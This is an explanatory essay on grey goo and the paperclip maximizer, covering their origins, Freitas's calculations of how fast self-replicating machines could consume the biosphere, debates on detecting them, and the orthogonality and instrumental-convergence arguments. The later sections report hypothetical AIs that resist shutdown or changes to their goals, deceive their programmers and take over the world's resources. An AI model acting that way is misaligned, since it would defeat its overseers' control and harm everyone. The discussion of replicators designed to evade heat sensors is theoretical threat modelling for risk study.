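# Grey goo and the paperclip maximizer: two images of runaway matter conversion

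## What do the two images say, and how are they connected?

Grey goo and the paperclip maximizer are two hypothetical catastrophes in which something people have made converts the Earth into worthless material. In grey goo, tiny machines that copy themselves consume the living world to make more copies. The paperclip maximizer is an artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human, that uses up the planet because its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Nobody has built either. The American engineer Eric Drexler introduced grey goo in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The paperclip maximizer appeared in 2003 in the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher on the dangers of AI, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, who knew each other's work.

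The grey goo and paperclip maximizer stories are loosely connected. All three men expected the same technology, and all three worried about it and AI together. The stories' endings are so alike that a reader could take the second for a retelling of the first with a computer in charge, but the available evidence doesn't show whether anyone based one on the other.

### Building with molecules

Drexler writes in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2023), a later edition of the book, that "arranged one way, atoms make up soil, air, and water"; arranged another way, they make up strawberries. In his view, all technology arranges atoms, from chipping flint to machining aluminium for spacecraft, and people still do it crudely. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposal to do it exactly, by placing molecules one after another where the design specifies. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for *Times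 Higher Education*, Drexler explains that he introduced the word "nanotechnology" for the physicist Richard Feynman's idea of very small machines that make products correct to the atom.

A hypothetical machine called an assembler would do this work. Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, an explainer on a nanotechnology website, describes assemblers as microscopic devices that could build structures atom by atom, "including copies of themselves". The danger comes from the copying. An assembler is an arrangement of atoms, so a machine that can build almost any arrangement should be able to build another assembler, as long as it has instructions, energy and raw material.

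A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself from materials around it. Bacteria are replicators, and an assembler with instructions for building its own kind would be one too. Most conceivable replicators pose no threat. In an early chapter, Drexler explains the idea with a replicator that floats in a bottle of chemicals and stops copying itself when the chemicals run out. Grey goo requires a replicator that can live on what it finds outdoors.

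### Drexler's passage of 1986

Drexler describes that kind of replicator in chapter 11. He imagines artificial "plants" that could outcompete real ones, even with "leaves" no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s, and crowd the biosphere with foliage that no animal can eat. Tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could outcompete real bacteria, spread like pollen on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas quotes this passage at length in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) before calculating how fast such a disaster could happen.

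Grey goo would spread through a familiar kind of ecological competition. A replicator takes the material and energy that living things depend on, or the living things themselves, and makes copies that do the same. It doesn't need a plan, hostility or a model of the world to do this. Freitas thought "global ecophagy", the eating of the world's ecosystems, was a more proper name for the scenario than grey goo.

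Drexler warned that dangerous replicators could easily be too tough, small and quick to stop, "at least if we make no preparation", and added that people already have trouble enough with viruses and fruit flies. He concluded, "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers."

Nanowerk, like most later accounts, credits Drexler with coining the name "grey goo", but his own text presents it as the name the threat already had among nanotechnology's insiders. He explains that the name is meant to make runaway replicators sound dull, though masses of them need be neither grey nor gooey. Machines able to wipe out life could still be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass". They may be the better design by evolutionary standards, Drexler says, but "this need not make them valuable".

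Drexler's point in that remark is that success at spreading shows only that something spreads well. He is answering someone who thinks of evolution as progress and might reason that whatever displaces us must be the next stage, so we have no business complaining. A weed that covers a meadow grows well there, but that doesn't mean the meadow has improved, and the same reasoning applies to a machine that covers the whole biosphere.

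In the same chapter, Drexler warns that advanced AI systems might displace us too, "depending on their natures and their goals". The two threats were therefore discussed together from the start, but his mention of goals already distinguishes them. We can ask about an AI system's goals, whereas we predict what a replicator will do from what it can digest and how quickly it copies itself. Drexler's phrase leaves open what a dangerous goal would look like and whether it would have to be cruel or ambitious, and the paperclip example answers with a goal that is neither.

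### Bostrom's two passages of 2003

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community achieves more than any single scientist, but it doesn't qualify either, because it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it.

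Bostrom mentions paperclips twice. The first time, he is warning readers not to assume that an artificial mind would want what people want. A superintelligence might have serving humanity as its highest goal, with no urge to rebel. It might equally have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". The passage is about which minds are possible, and it uses paperclips as an example of a silly thing for a brilliant mind to care about. It doesn't describe anything happening to the Earth.

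Three sections later, Bostrom discusses what could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal system and end up with a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It would convert the whole Earth, and then more and more of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". In this version the planet becomes factories, a sensible first step toward making a very large number of paperclips, whereas in most retellings it is turned directly into paperclips.

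An AI of this kind is an optimizer, a system that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal. Theorists usually write the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. An ideal optimizer takes whichever action it expects to lead to the highest number. For the paperclip maximizer, the number is the count of paperclips, so a world with a million people and ten paperclips scores lower than a world with no people and eleven paperclips.

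An exchange from February 2004 shows how foreign such a fixed goal is to ordinary thinking about purposes. On SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, Keith Henson suggested that a paperclip-making AI might start to wonder what paperclips are for. It might then try plastic instead of metal, or move on to report covers, which keep pages together better. Eventually it might stop making paper fasteners and make magnetic media instead. Yudkowsky, in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (2004), replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson was treating paperclips as a means to tidy paperwork, as any person would, but for the system under discussion they are the final goal. It can learn whatever helps it make more of them without that learning changing the goal.

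Bostrom names a technology that a superintelligence could use to rebuild a planet, though he does not describe the process. He expects "mature molecular manufacturing", for which he cites *Engines of Creation*, to be among the inventions a superintelligence develops soon after its arrival. The applications he lists include advanced weapons, very powerful computers, and self-reproducing probes that travel between the stars. The paperclip maximizer can therefore have everything that makes grey goo dangerous, including self-copying machines. It would use them as tools, and could stop using them if something else made paperclips faster.

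Bostrom also compares the risks of superintelligence and nanotechnology, but he leaves grey goo out of the comparison. The only nanotechnology danger he mentions is that people might deliberately use it in war or terrorism. He argues that if superintelligence comes first, it may spare humanity the dangers of nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then face superintelligence anyway. He concludes that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, carries the lowest overall risk. The paperclip example, which some readers may know only as an argument for stopping AI, appears in the same paper as this recommendation.

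### Who wrote "paperclips" first?

The earliest known dated use of the paperclip example is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would lift the limits on human life. He wrote that he would be less disturbed if he thought the hostile AIs under discussion would have any of the qualities others had mentioned, but he expected "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not introduce or explain the example. In the same thread he offered AIXI-tl, a mathematical design for a general problem-solver by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as a system that would be "superhumanly effectual, unalterably hostile, and nonsentient". His sentence about paperclips includes the pointless goal and the powerful intellect, but not the conversion of the Earth.

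Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003, more than four months after Yudkowsky's message, and put it on his website within days. But conference papers usually go to the organizers well in advance, so Bostrom may have written his in the spring or even before March. The gap between the two dates is therefore weak evidence of who had the idea first.

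Asked about the origin of the paperclip example in a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, Yudkowsky answered "As far as I know, it's me" and then "It could still be Bostrom" (*Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, published in 2018 by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI). He recalled that someone had asked, in effect, who we are to constrain things smarter than ourselves, since whatever they create will surely be worthwhile. He had replied that an AI might end up with a "randomly rolled utility function" that reaches its maximum at a certain tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip.

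The March 2003 message fits the first half of this memory because it answers someone who expected too much of hostile AIs, but it doesn't mention molecular shapes. Yudkowsky believes he wrote an earlier and fuller version, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. No one has publicly produced it. Searches of the Extropians and SL4 archives have found no mention of paperclips before March 2003. These searches are only moderately reliable, since one of them dated the first SL4 discussion of the subject to June 2004, four months after the exchange with Henson.

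Later writers are a poor guide to who came up with the paperclip maximizer. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, states that Bostrom created the thought experiment. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter from 2025, also credits him, and describes an AI with the task of improving a paperclip factory's output. It combines this description with a phrase from Bostrom's 2003 paper, but the AI that manages a factory's production comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Paperclip Maximizer*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, first credited Bostrom's paper, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003, and then Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians. Its editors also renamed the AI a "squiggle maximizer" to match Yudkowsky's account of what he had meant.

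The two men also use the example differently. In Bostrom's version, the programmers make a mistake in designing the goal. Yudkowsky told Harris that no serious laboratory would be foolish enough to ask for paperclips, and that he was worried about a technical failure in which the builders ask for something sensible, fail to get that goal into the machine, and end up with something random. This difference would be equally unsurprising whether each man thought of paperclips independently or one heard the example from the other in conversation and adapted it to his own argument. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky twice in the paper, for other work, and credits nobody for the paperclips. He may have thought the example was his own, or that a one-line illustration was too minor to need a reference.

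Yudkowsky is the first person known to have used the word, and Bostrom wrote the first known text in which the machine consumes the Earth and moves on into space. It is still unknown who thought of the idea first.

### The same readers

Freitas's paper of April 2000 is stronger evidence of a connection with grey goo. It thanks Yudkowsky and nine other people for comments on earlier versions, so Yudkowsky had evidently read a detailed technical treatment of grey goo, in draft, almost three years before he wrote about paperclips. The paper opens by naming artificial intelligence, along with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, as a technology whose possible dangers people had begun to discuss.

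People were considering AI and nanotechnology together even earlier. In a message to the Extropians list titled *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Burkhead (1999) quotes a forecast in which Yudkowsky puts the "most realistic" date for AI that improves itself beyond human level at 2020, and "nanowar", a war fought with nanotechnology, before 2015. Another subscriber concluded that they would need a space vehicle to get out of harm's way. The forecast describes a race between the two technologies, as does Bostrom's argument about which should arrive first. Bostrom's references also suggest a connection to the same circle. He cites Drexler, Yudkowsky, and a book by Freitas on the medical uses of nanotechnology.

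These people also thought it likely that almost any kind of matter would one day be raw material for machines, and that the change could come too fast for anyone to react. Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip scenario, as he remembered it, depends heavily on this assumption. A goal best satisfied by molecules of a certain shape is a threat only if something can make those molecules in bulk, as Drexler's assemblers were supposed to do. Yudkowsky also described runaway conversion without paperclips, in an argument with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In that scenario, an AI misleads its programmer about its intentions, and a year later the solar system is "pure computronium", matter rearranged to do nothing except compute.

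None of this is evidence that Yudkowsky or Bostrom based the paperclip maximizer on grey goo. Their 2003 texts suggest that the image came from questions about motives. Yudkowsky was arguing about what a hostile AI would be like, and Bostrom about whether it would share human desires. Neither passage mentions replicators. The image of small machines overrunning a world was in any case older than Drexler's book. Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) is set on a planet dominated by swarms of tiny self-replicating robots.

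The two images are most alike in the argument they support, which is that neither reproductive success nor intelligence is proof of worth. Drexler chose a drab name so that nobody would mistake a successful replicator for a worthy successor to life. Yudkowsky says he chose paperclips as something "worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective", in answer to a man who was ready to leave the future to whatever proved smarter than us. The argument is natural enough that the two could have reached it independently.

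## How fast could mindless replicators convert matter, and what would slow them?

Drexler gave no calculation for his forecast that replicators could turn the biosphere to dust "in a matter of days", but earlier in the same book he had worked out how fast one might copy itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote the example at length. Drexler imagines a machine of a billion atoms, with several arms, a tape of instructions and a simple computer. At a million atoms a second it builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions. If only the original machine did any building, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. But every copy builds copies too, so the population doubles 36 times:

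2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

Those 68 billion machines would weigh about a milligram if they were mostly carbon. Drexler calculates that, with enough raw material, the population would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two, but the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before then. A doubling population is negligible for nearly all of its history, then runs short of everything within a few doublings. The speed of grey goo therefore depends on what runs short first, and Freitas's 2000 paper was the first attempt to calculate that.

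### Two hours on paper

Freitas, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, begins with the case in which nothing runs short until the food is gone. The mass of machines then grows as

M = M₀ · exp(t/T)

where M₀ is the mass at the start, t the time elapsed and T the replication time. (The formula has e in it and not 2 because he lets each part of a new machine start work as soon as it is complete.) His smallest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms and a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. He puts the living world at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, of which 23% is carbon, so machines of diamond-like material could reach a final mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. With a replication time of 100 seconds,

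t = T · ln(M/M₀) = 100 × ln(7 × 10³²) ≈ 7,600 seconds

or a little over two hours. Because of the logarithm, the amount of food hardly matters: a second biosphere would add 70 seconds. The replication time matters in direct proportion. If machines start work only when they are complete, the population needs 109 doublings and about three hours.

The 100-second replication time is the least certain number here. Freitas bases it on Drexler's theoretical design for an arm that would place about a million molecules a second, and on his own estimate that a free-living assembler needs at least two such arms and a small computer. He also considers a replication time of one second, which would consume the biosphere in 76 seconds, but thinks it is probably unachievable because arms moving that fast would overheat and make mistakes. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to replicate, and they can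 digest only certain foods. In J. Storrs Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* (1999), a simple replicator needs 10¹¹ steps to copy itself, which takes about 28 hours. At that rate, the same 109 doublings would take four months.

*Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* gives a reason to expect the slower figures. Bacteria copy themselves quickly because the food web around them supplies much of what they need, whereas the lichen, perhaps the simplest self-sufficient replicator, grows slowly. Szabo suspects a basic trade-off between generality and speed. Grey goo would have some of the bacterium's advantage because it eats ready-made living matter, but it would also have to digest wood, bone, leaves and beetles, and no bacterium digests all of these.

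### Wind, sulfur and fuel

Replicators that start in one place have to travel. Freitas assumes that they drift or fly at about the speed of the wind, v = 10 metres a second, and estimates that covering the Earth takes at least

t = (1/v) · √(4πR²/N)

where R is the Earth's radius and N the number of release points. From a single point this takes nearly a month. A hundred points cut it to three days, and a million points, some 20 kilometres apart, to 40 minutes. So the wind would be a serious obstacle to an accident in one laboratory, and hardly any obstacle to someone with a fleet of aircraft. Machines in the middle of an area they have already stripped also stop copying, and growth along an advancing edge is much slower than exponential.

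Replicators also need the right elements. The nanomachine designs that Freitas examined contain between 3.65% and 7.98% sulfur by weight. The human body, his stand-in for living matter, contains 0.197%, and the Earth's crust contains less. To collect enough sulfur from living matter, a replicator would have to process 19 to 41 times as much material as it would if the material matched its own composition, and replication would take 19 to 41 times as long. At worst, a replication time of 100 seconds would become more than an hour. Fluorine, nitrogen and phosphorus could cause smaller delays. These delays apply to particular designs, and Freitas expects that careful engineers could avoid most of them for every element except sulfur.

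Energy is a looser constraint. A square metre of land carries about 10 kg of living matter with roughly 10⁸ joules of usable chemical energy, at least ten times what sunlight delivers there in a working day. Burning the whole biosphere would use only 0.5% of the oxygen in the air. But diamond stores more energy than the same volume of wood or protein, so living matter may not contain enough energy to turn all of its own carbon into diamond machines. The leftover carbon would probably enter the air as carbon dioxide.

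### The heat problem

Freitas thinks waste heat would limit grey goo more than anything else. He cites Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of carbon-rich product by straightforward methods, with no special effort to save energy, gives off about 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat. For comparison, burning a kilogram of wood releases 19 MJ.

The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space. In the model, sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, and a surface at temperature Θ, in kelvin, radiates 2.8 × 10⁷ × Θ⁴ watts. The difference is the heat that replicators can give off without pushing the surface above Θ:

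P = 2.8 × 10⁷ × Θ⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts

With no replicators, the two terms balance at 281 K, or 8°C. The real Earth is warmer because of greenhouse gases, which the model leaves out. If the surface warms by only about 4°C, to 285 K, the replicators can give off about 10¹⁶ watts. Freitas estimates that the last doubling, which converts the second half of the biosphere, releases 5 × 10²³ joules. At 10¹⁶ watts, releasing that heat takes 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

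At 300 K (27°C), the heat allowance is five times larger and the last doubling takes nearly four months. The limit also slows the earlier doublings. Each produces half as much machinery as the next and takes half as long, so the whole heat-limited period lasts about twice as long as its final doubling (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). This explains Freitas's figure of seven months. The machines would reach the limit in under two hours, when they amounted to 0.001% of the biosphere, and would then need seven months for the last 17 doublings. His figure of 20 months at 285 K covers only the final doubling, so the full period at that temperature would last more than three years.

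His results for the last doubling vary enormously with the heat per kilogram:

| Surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (100°C) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

He dismisses temperatures above roughly the boiling point of water, because boiling would prevent the machines from using any chemistry that works in solution. Wood can catch fire at about 500 K.

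The oceans could absorb the energy of the entire biosphere and warm by about a hundredth of a degree, but the replicators would release it as heat on leaves and soil, under an insulating layer of still air. Freitas calculates that even if they took six months to consume the biosphere, a single centimetre of that air would be about 4°C warmer at the bottom than at the top, enough for satellites of the time to detect.

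The 5 × 10²³ joules looks too high by his own figures. It amounts to 100 MJ for every kilogram of the living world, but 100 MJ is the energy needed to make a kilogram of finished machine, and he expects less than a quarter of the mass to become machine. It is also about five times the energy that he says burning the whole biosphere would release. Replicators could draw the rest from sunlight, but the balance already counts sunlight. The last doubling makes about 6 × 10¹⁴ kg of machine, which at 100 MJ/kg takes 6 × 10²² joules. With this total, the seven months at 300 K shrink to about four weeks, and the 20 months at 285 K to about ten weeks. Heat still makes the process take hundreds of times longer than the theoretical two hours.

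### Why living matter, and why not by accident?

The biosphere is less than a billionth of the Earth's mass, and Freitas expects ordinary replicators to leave nearly all of the rest unconverted. Rock contains about 320 parts per million of carbon, compared with 230,000 in living things, and is a very poor fuel. The natural radioactivity of the crust supplies around 10⁻⁷ watts per cubic metre, while nanomachine designs need at least 10⁵. Living matter is unusual in providing both carbon and the energy to process it.

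Freitas considers replicators that use silicon, aluminium and iron in place of carbon and live on sunlight, spreading over bare rock as lichens do. They would take about 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere, and would by then have converted the top centimetre of the continents. He also considers replicators that feed on methane and dissolved carbon dioxide in the sea, then come ashore in large numbers. The sea contains more than ten times as much carbon as all living things. Both kinds of replicator would be dangerous to life, but they would convert only a thin layer at the planet's surface.

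He argues from engineering, without calculation, that such a machine is unlikely to arise by accident. A machine that can eat every kind of living tissue in the open must meet many exacting requirements at once, so he thinks one could appear only after a long and deliberate effort, or from experiments meant to create general-purpose artificial life. He sees a more immediate danger in a simple replicator that eats one plentiful material and is carried around by it. His example is one that eats the rubber in tyres and the tar in asphalt, and that cars and aircraft would spread from road to road. The world's asphalt weighs about 0.6% as much as the biosphere.

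This argument is plausible for accidents, because a small mistake in a factory robot's design would not produce a working omnivorous replicator. But it does not rule out people building one deliberately, and they could also release it at a million places at once.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Freitas concludes that every scenario he examined seems to allow early detection and therefore an effective defence. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, posted to the Extropians mailing list on 13 May 2000, the programmer Hal Finney welcomed having hard numbers at last but found the 20-month case absurd, because it describes replicators that eat the whole biosphere while trying to avoid notice. He imagined someone saying "Hey, we just lost New York" and being told that it couldn't be so because the temperature hadn't risen enough. Robert Bradbury, who had commented on Freitas's drafts, agreed that the case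 made little sense as a story but defended it as a way of setting limits.

Finney's more damaging objection concerns the 100 MJ. Drexler's estimate was for systems whose designers don't care about wasted heat, and a designer trying to escape detection would care a great deal. Plants manage 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix. At 10 MJ/kg, Finney pointed out, seven months become about three weeks. (With the smaller heat total worked out above, they become less than three days, and Drexler's "matter of days" looks about right again.)

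Bradbury answered that more efficient replicators would be slower. Cells move most molecules by diffusion, which is slow but generates little heat, and he knew of no evidence that a process could be both fast and efficient. He also expected early machines to do worse than biology, which has had billions of years to improve. That is a fair point about early machines, but the loss of speed matters little, because once replicators reach the heat limit, their growth already depends on how fast the planet can cool. If cutting the heat to 10 MJ/kg made a replicator a hundred times slower, it would copy itself in just under three hours. By Freitas's equations, it would reach the limit in about eight days, compared with two hours for the fast one, but it would finish roughly three weeks after that, months ahead of the fast one.

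Finney also thought that Freitas treated detection as the hard part, while most people expected the fighting to be harder. Freitas sketches a force of 10²¹ microscopic robots, a form of Drexler's active shield, that would visit every cell of every plant and animal on Earth about once a year. Finney considered this among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, yet Freitas had matched it against attackers less efficient than green plants. Finney wrote that by the time anyone had built it, grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over". Yudkowsky agreed with Finney and added that real weapons would not wait to be caught. If the defenders' robots can detect a replicator, the replicator may be able to detect them and hide.

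Bradbury replied that a defence can start with what already exists, such as sensors for heat and unusual gases, and grow more elaborate as the threat does. He assumed that attackers and defenders would be at about the same technical level. He admitted that when he first read the draft, he thought that 20 months was far too fast and that "we are all doomed". He changed his mind only after thinking through the possible responses. His margin of safety therefore depends on someone preparing those responses beforehand.

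The next day Finney described an attack meant to defeat heat sensors. Billions of seeds drift around the world as dust for months and then start copying together, so no single spot stands out. By the time the planet is 4°C warmer, the machines need to multiply their heat output only about 70 times to bring the surface to the boiling point. That takes six or seven doublings, or about ten minutes, but the temperature would lag behind the heat output. Going by Freitas's figure for the heat capacity of living matter, the forests would need well over an hour to reach the boiling point, which is still little warning.

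Bradbury objected that growth could never be so even. Deserts, ice and open ocean have too little food or energy, so the replicators would form hot spots in the rich places, and a worldwide network of chemical sensors would detect their exhaust gases. He is right about the unevenness, but a hot spot the size of a rainforest is hard to treat as a local outbreak. Eugene Leitl, another subscriber, noted that satellites need a clear line of sight and that a designed replicator would spread quietly before doing anything that gave off much heat. To destroy the replicators, Bradbury suggested lines of radioactive waste and, as a last resort, nuclear weapons. These would stop the replicators but are dangerous themselves, which supports Finney's point that finding grey goo and getting rid of it safely are separate problems.

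Peter McCluskey, writing on another mailing list a few days later, questioned whether the heat limit was the right measure. Replicators might do the low-temperature chemistry first and the rest later, or carry heat away from the advancing edge to ground they had already stripped. They might also cut up living things, turn a tenth of the material into copies and store the rest to convert later. Destruction would then spread about ten times faster than Freitas's analysis allows. Nobody on the list calculated the energy needed to kill the biosphere, which is the figure that matters to us.

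Freitas's own paper supports McCluskey here. Freitas calculates that in a deliberate attack, about 40 grams of microscopic robots, or 0.06% of the victim's weight, could kill a person in one second by drilling through tissue. A replicator that only has to kill needs to convert very little of its victim into machines, so it gives off only a small fraction of the heat of full conversion. Freitas urges defenders to strike while the machines are still multiplying, when they have to copy themselves and fend off the defence at the same time. Defenders also benefit at that stage because wrecking a machine is easier than building one. Once the machines stop copying and start killing, preparation is the only advantage the defenders keep in full.

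Replicators slow enough to stay hidden from heat sensors would need many years to do their work, and plants would grow back in the meantime. Freitas estimates that the replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the biosphere every year just to outpace this regrowth.

### Three and a half hours

Freitas himself raised the least reassuring case. If replicators could be made almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, this "gray dust", as he calls it, could feed on air, run on sunlight and stay airborne. Each machine, with a radius of 275 nanometres, would copy itself in about 2,750 seconds. Starting from one machine, and ignoring the time needed to spread around the world, the dust would dim the sun by 1% after 1.85 days and cover the whole sky after 2.0 days. Freitas takes 1% as the smallest change that instruments of the time could reliably detect, which would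 leave about 3.5 hours between detection and full coverage.

The warning is so short because gray dust can cover the sky after converting well under 1% of the carbon in the air. At that point, the combined cross-section of the machines equals the surface area of the Earth. Heat never limits its growth. Once the sky is full, the machines shade one another and growth stops being exponential, so Freitas expects defenders to catch up. He proposes a million launch sites, each sending up 88 kg of robots that carry pieces of a net fine enough to filter the entire atmosphere. One sweep would take about 24 hours.

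Finney called this "an amazingly virulent threat" and doubted that the net would work, since missing a few machines means starting again. He also doubted that anyone could build a replicator from only those four elements, because most large nanomachine designs need others. Freitas had thought it very difficult but possible in theory. One fine-positioning device he looked at was already 91% made of those elements.

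Some of the assumptions behind the 3.5-hour estimate make it too short. A cloud from a single release point would take weeks to circle the globe and would be visible locally long before then. Randomly scattered dust of that density would also let about a third of direct sunlight through. Freitas suggests that better dust monitors might detect the machines when their total mass was a hundred-millionth of its final value, which would extend the warning time to about 14 hours.

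Yudkowsky found an assumption that errs the other way, making replication look too slow. Ultraviolet light breaks chemical bonds, so Freitas wraps each machine in a graphite shield that makes up about 99% of its volume, on the assumption that a single broken bond inside is fatal. This is cautious for showing that nanomachines can work, but not for setting an upper limit on how fast they can multiply. Yudkowsky would have calculated the limit for machines that survive a thousand breaks or more. Replication time is proportional to radius, so a tougher machine of 100 nanometres would cut the time from 3.5 hours to little more than one.

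Early detection is thus possible in all of Freitas's cases, as he says, but what "early" means ranges from years to an afternoon.

### Can chemistry build such a machine?

All of these figures assume a working replicator. The chemist Richard Smalley later argued with Drexler over whether assemblers were possible at all, and the physical arguments since then have mostly compared the proposed machine with a living cell. The comparison is apt because grey goo would have to outcompete cells, and a replicator with no important ability that bacteria lack would be just another competitor for food.

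Very small parts stick together unless a liquid separates them, and inside a cell that liquid is water. A dry machine with a vacuum inside avoids unwanted reactions, but gas leaks in whenever it takes in raw material through its walls, and pumping the gas out takes energy. It is hard to build diamond without a vacuum, because the fragments that bond to a diamond surface at ordinary temperatures are so reactive that they would react with water, air and most of the machine's other tools. Diamond is also very hard to take apart, which is a problem for a device that has to open its own shell to reproduce.

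Heat also makes precise assembly difficult, because molecules shake violently at room temperature. Enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in cells, tolerate the shaking because they are flexible, and they work by changing shape. An arm that places atoms exactly has to be stiff, so if it needs something like an enzyme at its tip, the tip will move too much to be precise. Metal parts would corrode quickly at this size, and a machine that used much iron would grow slowly, since a shortage of iron already limits the growth of algae in parts of the ocean. Solving these problems tends to lead back to soft, wet machinery made from common elements, much like a bacterium.

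Drexler's supporters reply that he did consider thermal shaking, in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), and that his machines place atoms by rigid mechanical force and need no enzymes. They also object that the argument against these machines has many steps, so its conclusion may not hold if an engineer finds a way around one or two of them. Evolution can reach a design only through small steps, each of which has to survive, so the absence of diamond bacteria is weak evidence that nobody could make one. No experiment has settled the matter. The chemistry makes the tough, dry omnivore Drexler described in 1986 look much less likely than he supposed, but does not rule it out.

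Later physics lends support to Finney on heat, though. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2013), the physicist Jeremy England derived a minimum for the heat that any self-copying thing must give off, which depends on how fast it grows, how long it lasts and how ordered it is inside. He estimated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium, which can double in 20 minutes, gives off less than six times its minimum. The heat it gives off is roughly 5 MJ per kilogram of protein, half of what Finney had proposed for grey goo. The bacterium grows in a rich broth and builds protein, not diamond, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to Freitas's machines. But it shows that copying can be both fast and fairly cool, which Bradbury had doubted.

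A dangerous replicator might not need diamond. Biologists could in principle give a microbe an altered genetic code, so that existing viruses could not infect it, or an unfamiliar chemistry that its natural predators could not digest. It would grow no faster than other microbes and could not live everywhere, so the damage might take years rather than the days Drexler imagined.

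## Why would an AI with a harmless-sounding goal use up the world?

Grey goo would eat living things because it runs on them, and Freitas expected it to leave the rock underneath almost untouched. The paperclip maximizer is supposed to take the rock too, and then other planets. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The AI's goal always rewards more. However many paperclips there are, one more is better.
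2. The AI puts no value on anything else, people included.
3. It has great ability. It can work out how to turn almost any material into paperclips, or into equipment for making them, and it can carry out the plan.
4. Nobody is able to stop it.

Given all four, the conclusion takes little further reasoning. A forest contains matter and energy that could go into paperclips, and leaving it standing gains the AI nothing, so the plan expected to make the most paperclips uses it up. The AI need not dislike forests or people. Critics mostly accept this step but doubt that anyone would build an AI that fits the description. Defenders have tried to show that an AI could be dangerous even if it fits only loosely.

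### Clever minds and silly goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a very capable AI could have a goal this stupid. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is equally useful for any goal. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

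Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent AI could still pursue a goal like making paperclips, though many people's first reaction is that it would realize they aren't worth the trouble. If David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, discovering what is worthwhile wouldn't by itself change the AI's behaviour. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume, because even if moral knowledge can motivate, an AI might have a stronger desire that overrides it, or might plan superbly while lacking the ability to grasp moral facts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning how to satisfy it.

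Some combinations of intelligence and goals don't work. A very simple mind can't hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, the idealized problem-solver behind the design that Yudkowsky cited in 2003. Both versions are about which minds are possible, and neither gives the probability that a real project would produce a paperclip maximizer. Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligence any chosen goal might be hard in practice.

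### Means that suit almost any end

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued against the idea that an AI with a harmless goal will be harmless. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. For example, goal-seeking systems would try to understand and improve themselves, and self-improving systems would come to express their goals as utility functions.

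Bostrom adopted the idea but found the word "drive" misleading, because it suggests an urge. People with very different aims all have reason to file their tax returns, but nobody has a drive to do it. He used the term "instrumental convergence" instead. Certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. The paperclip AI has a reason to pursue each of these. For example, there would be fewer paperclips if someone switched it off or changed its goal to making staples.

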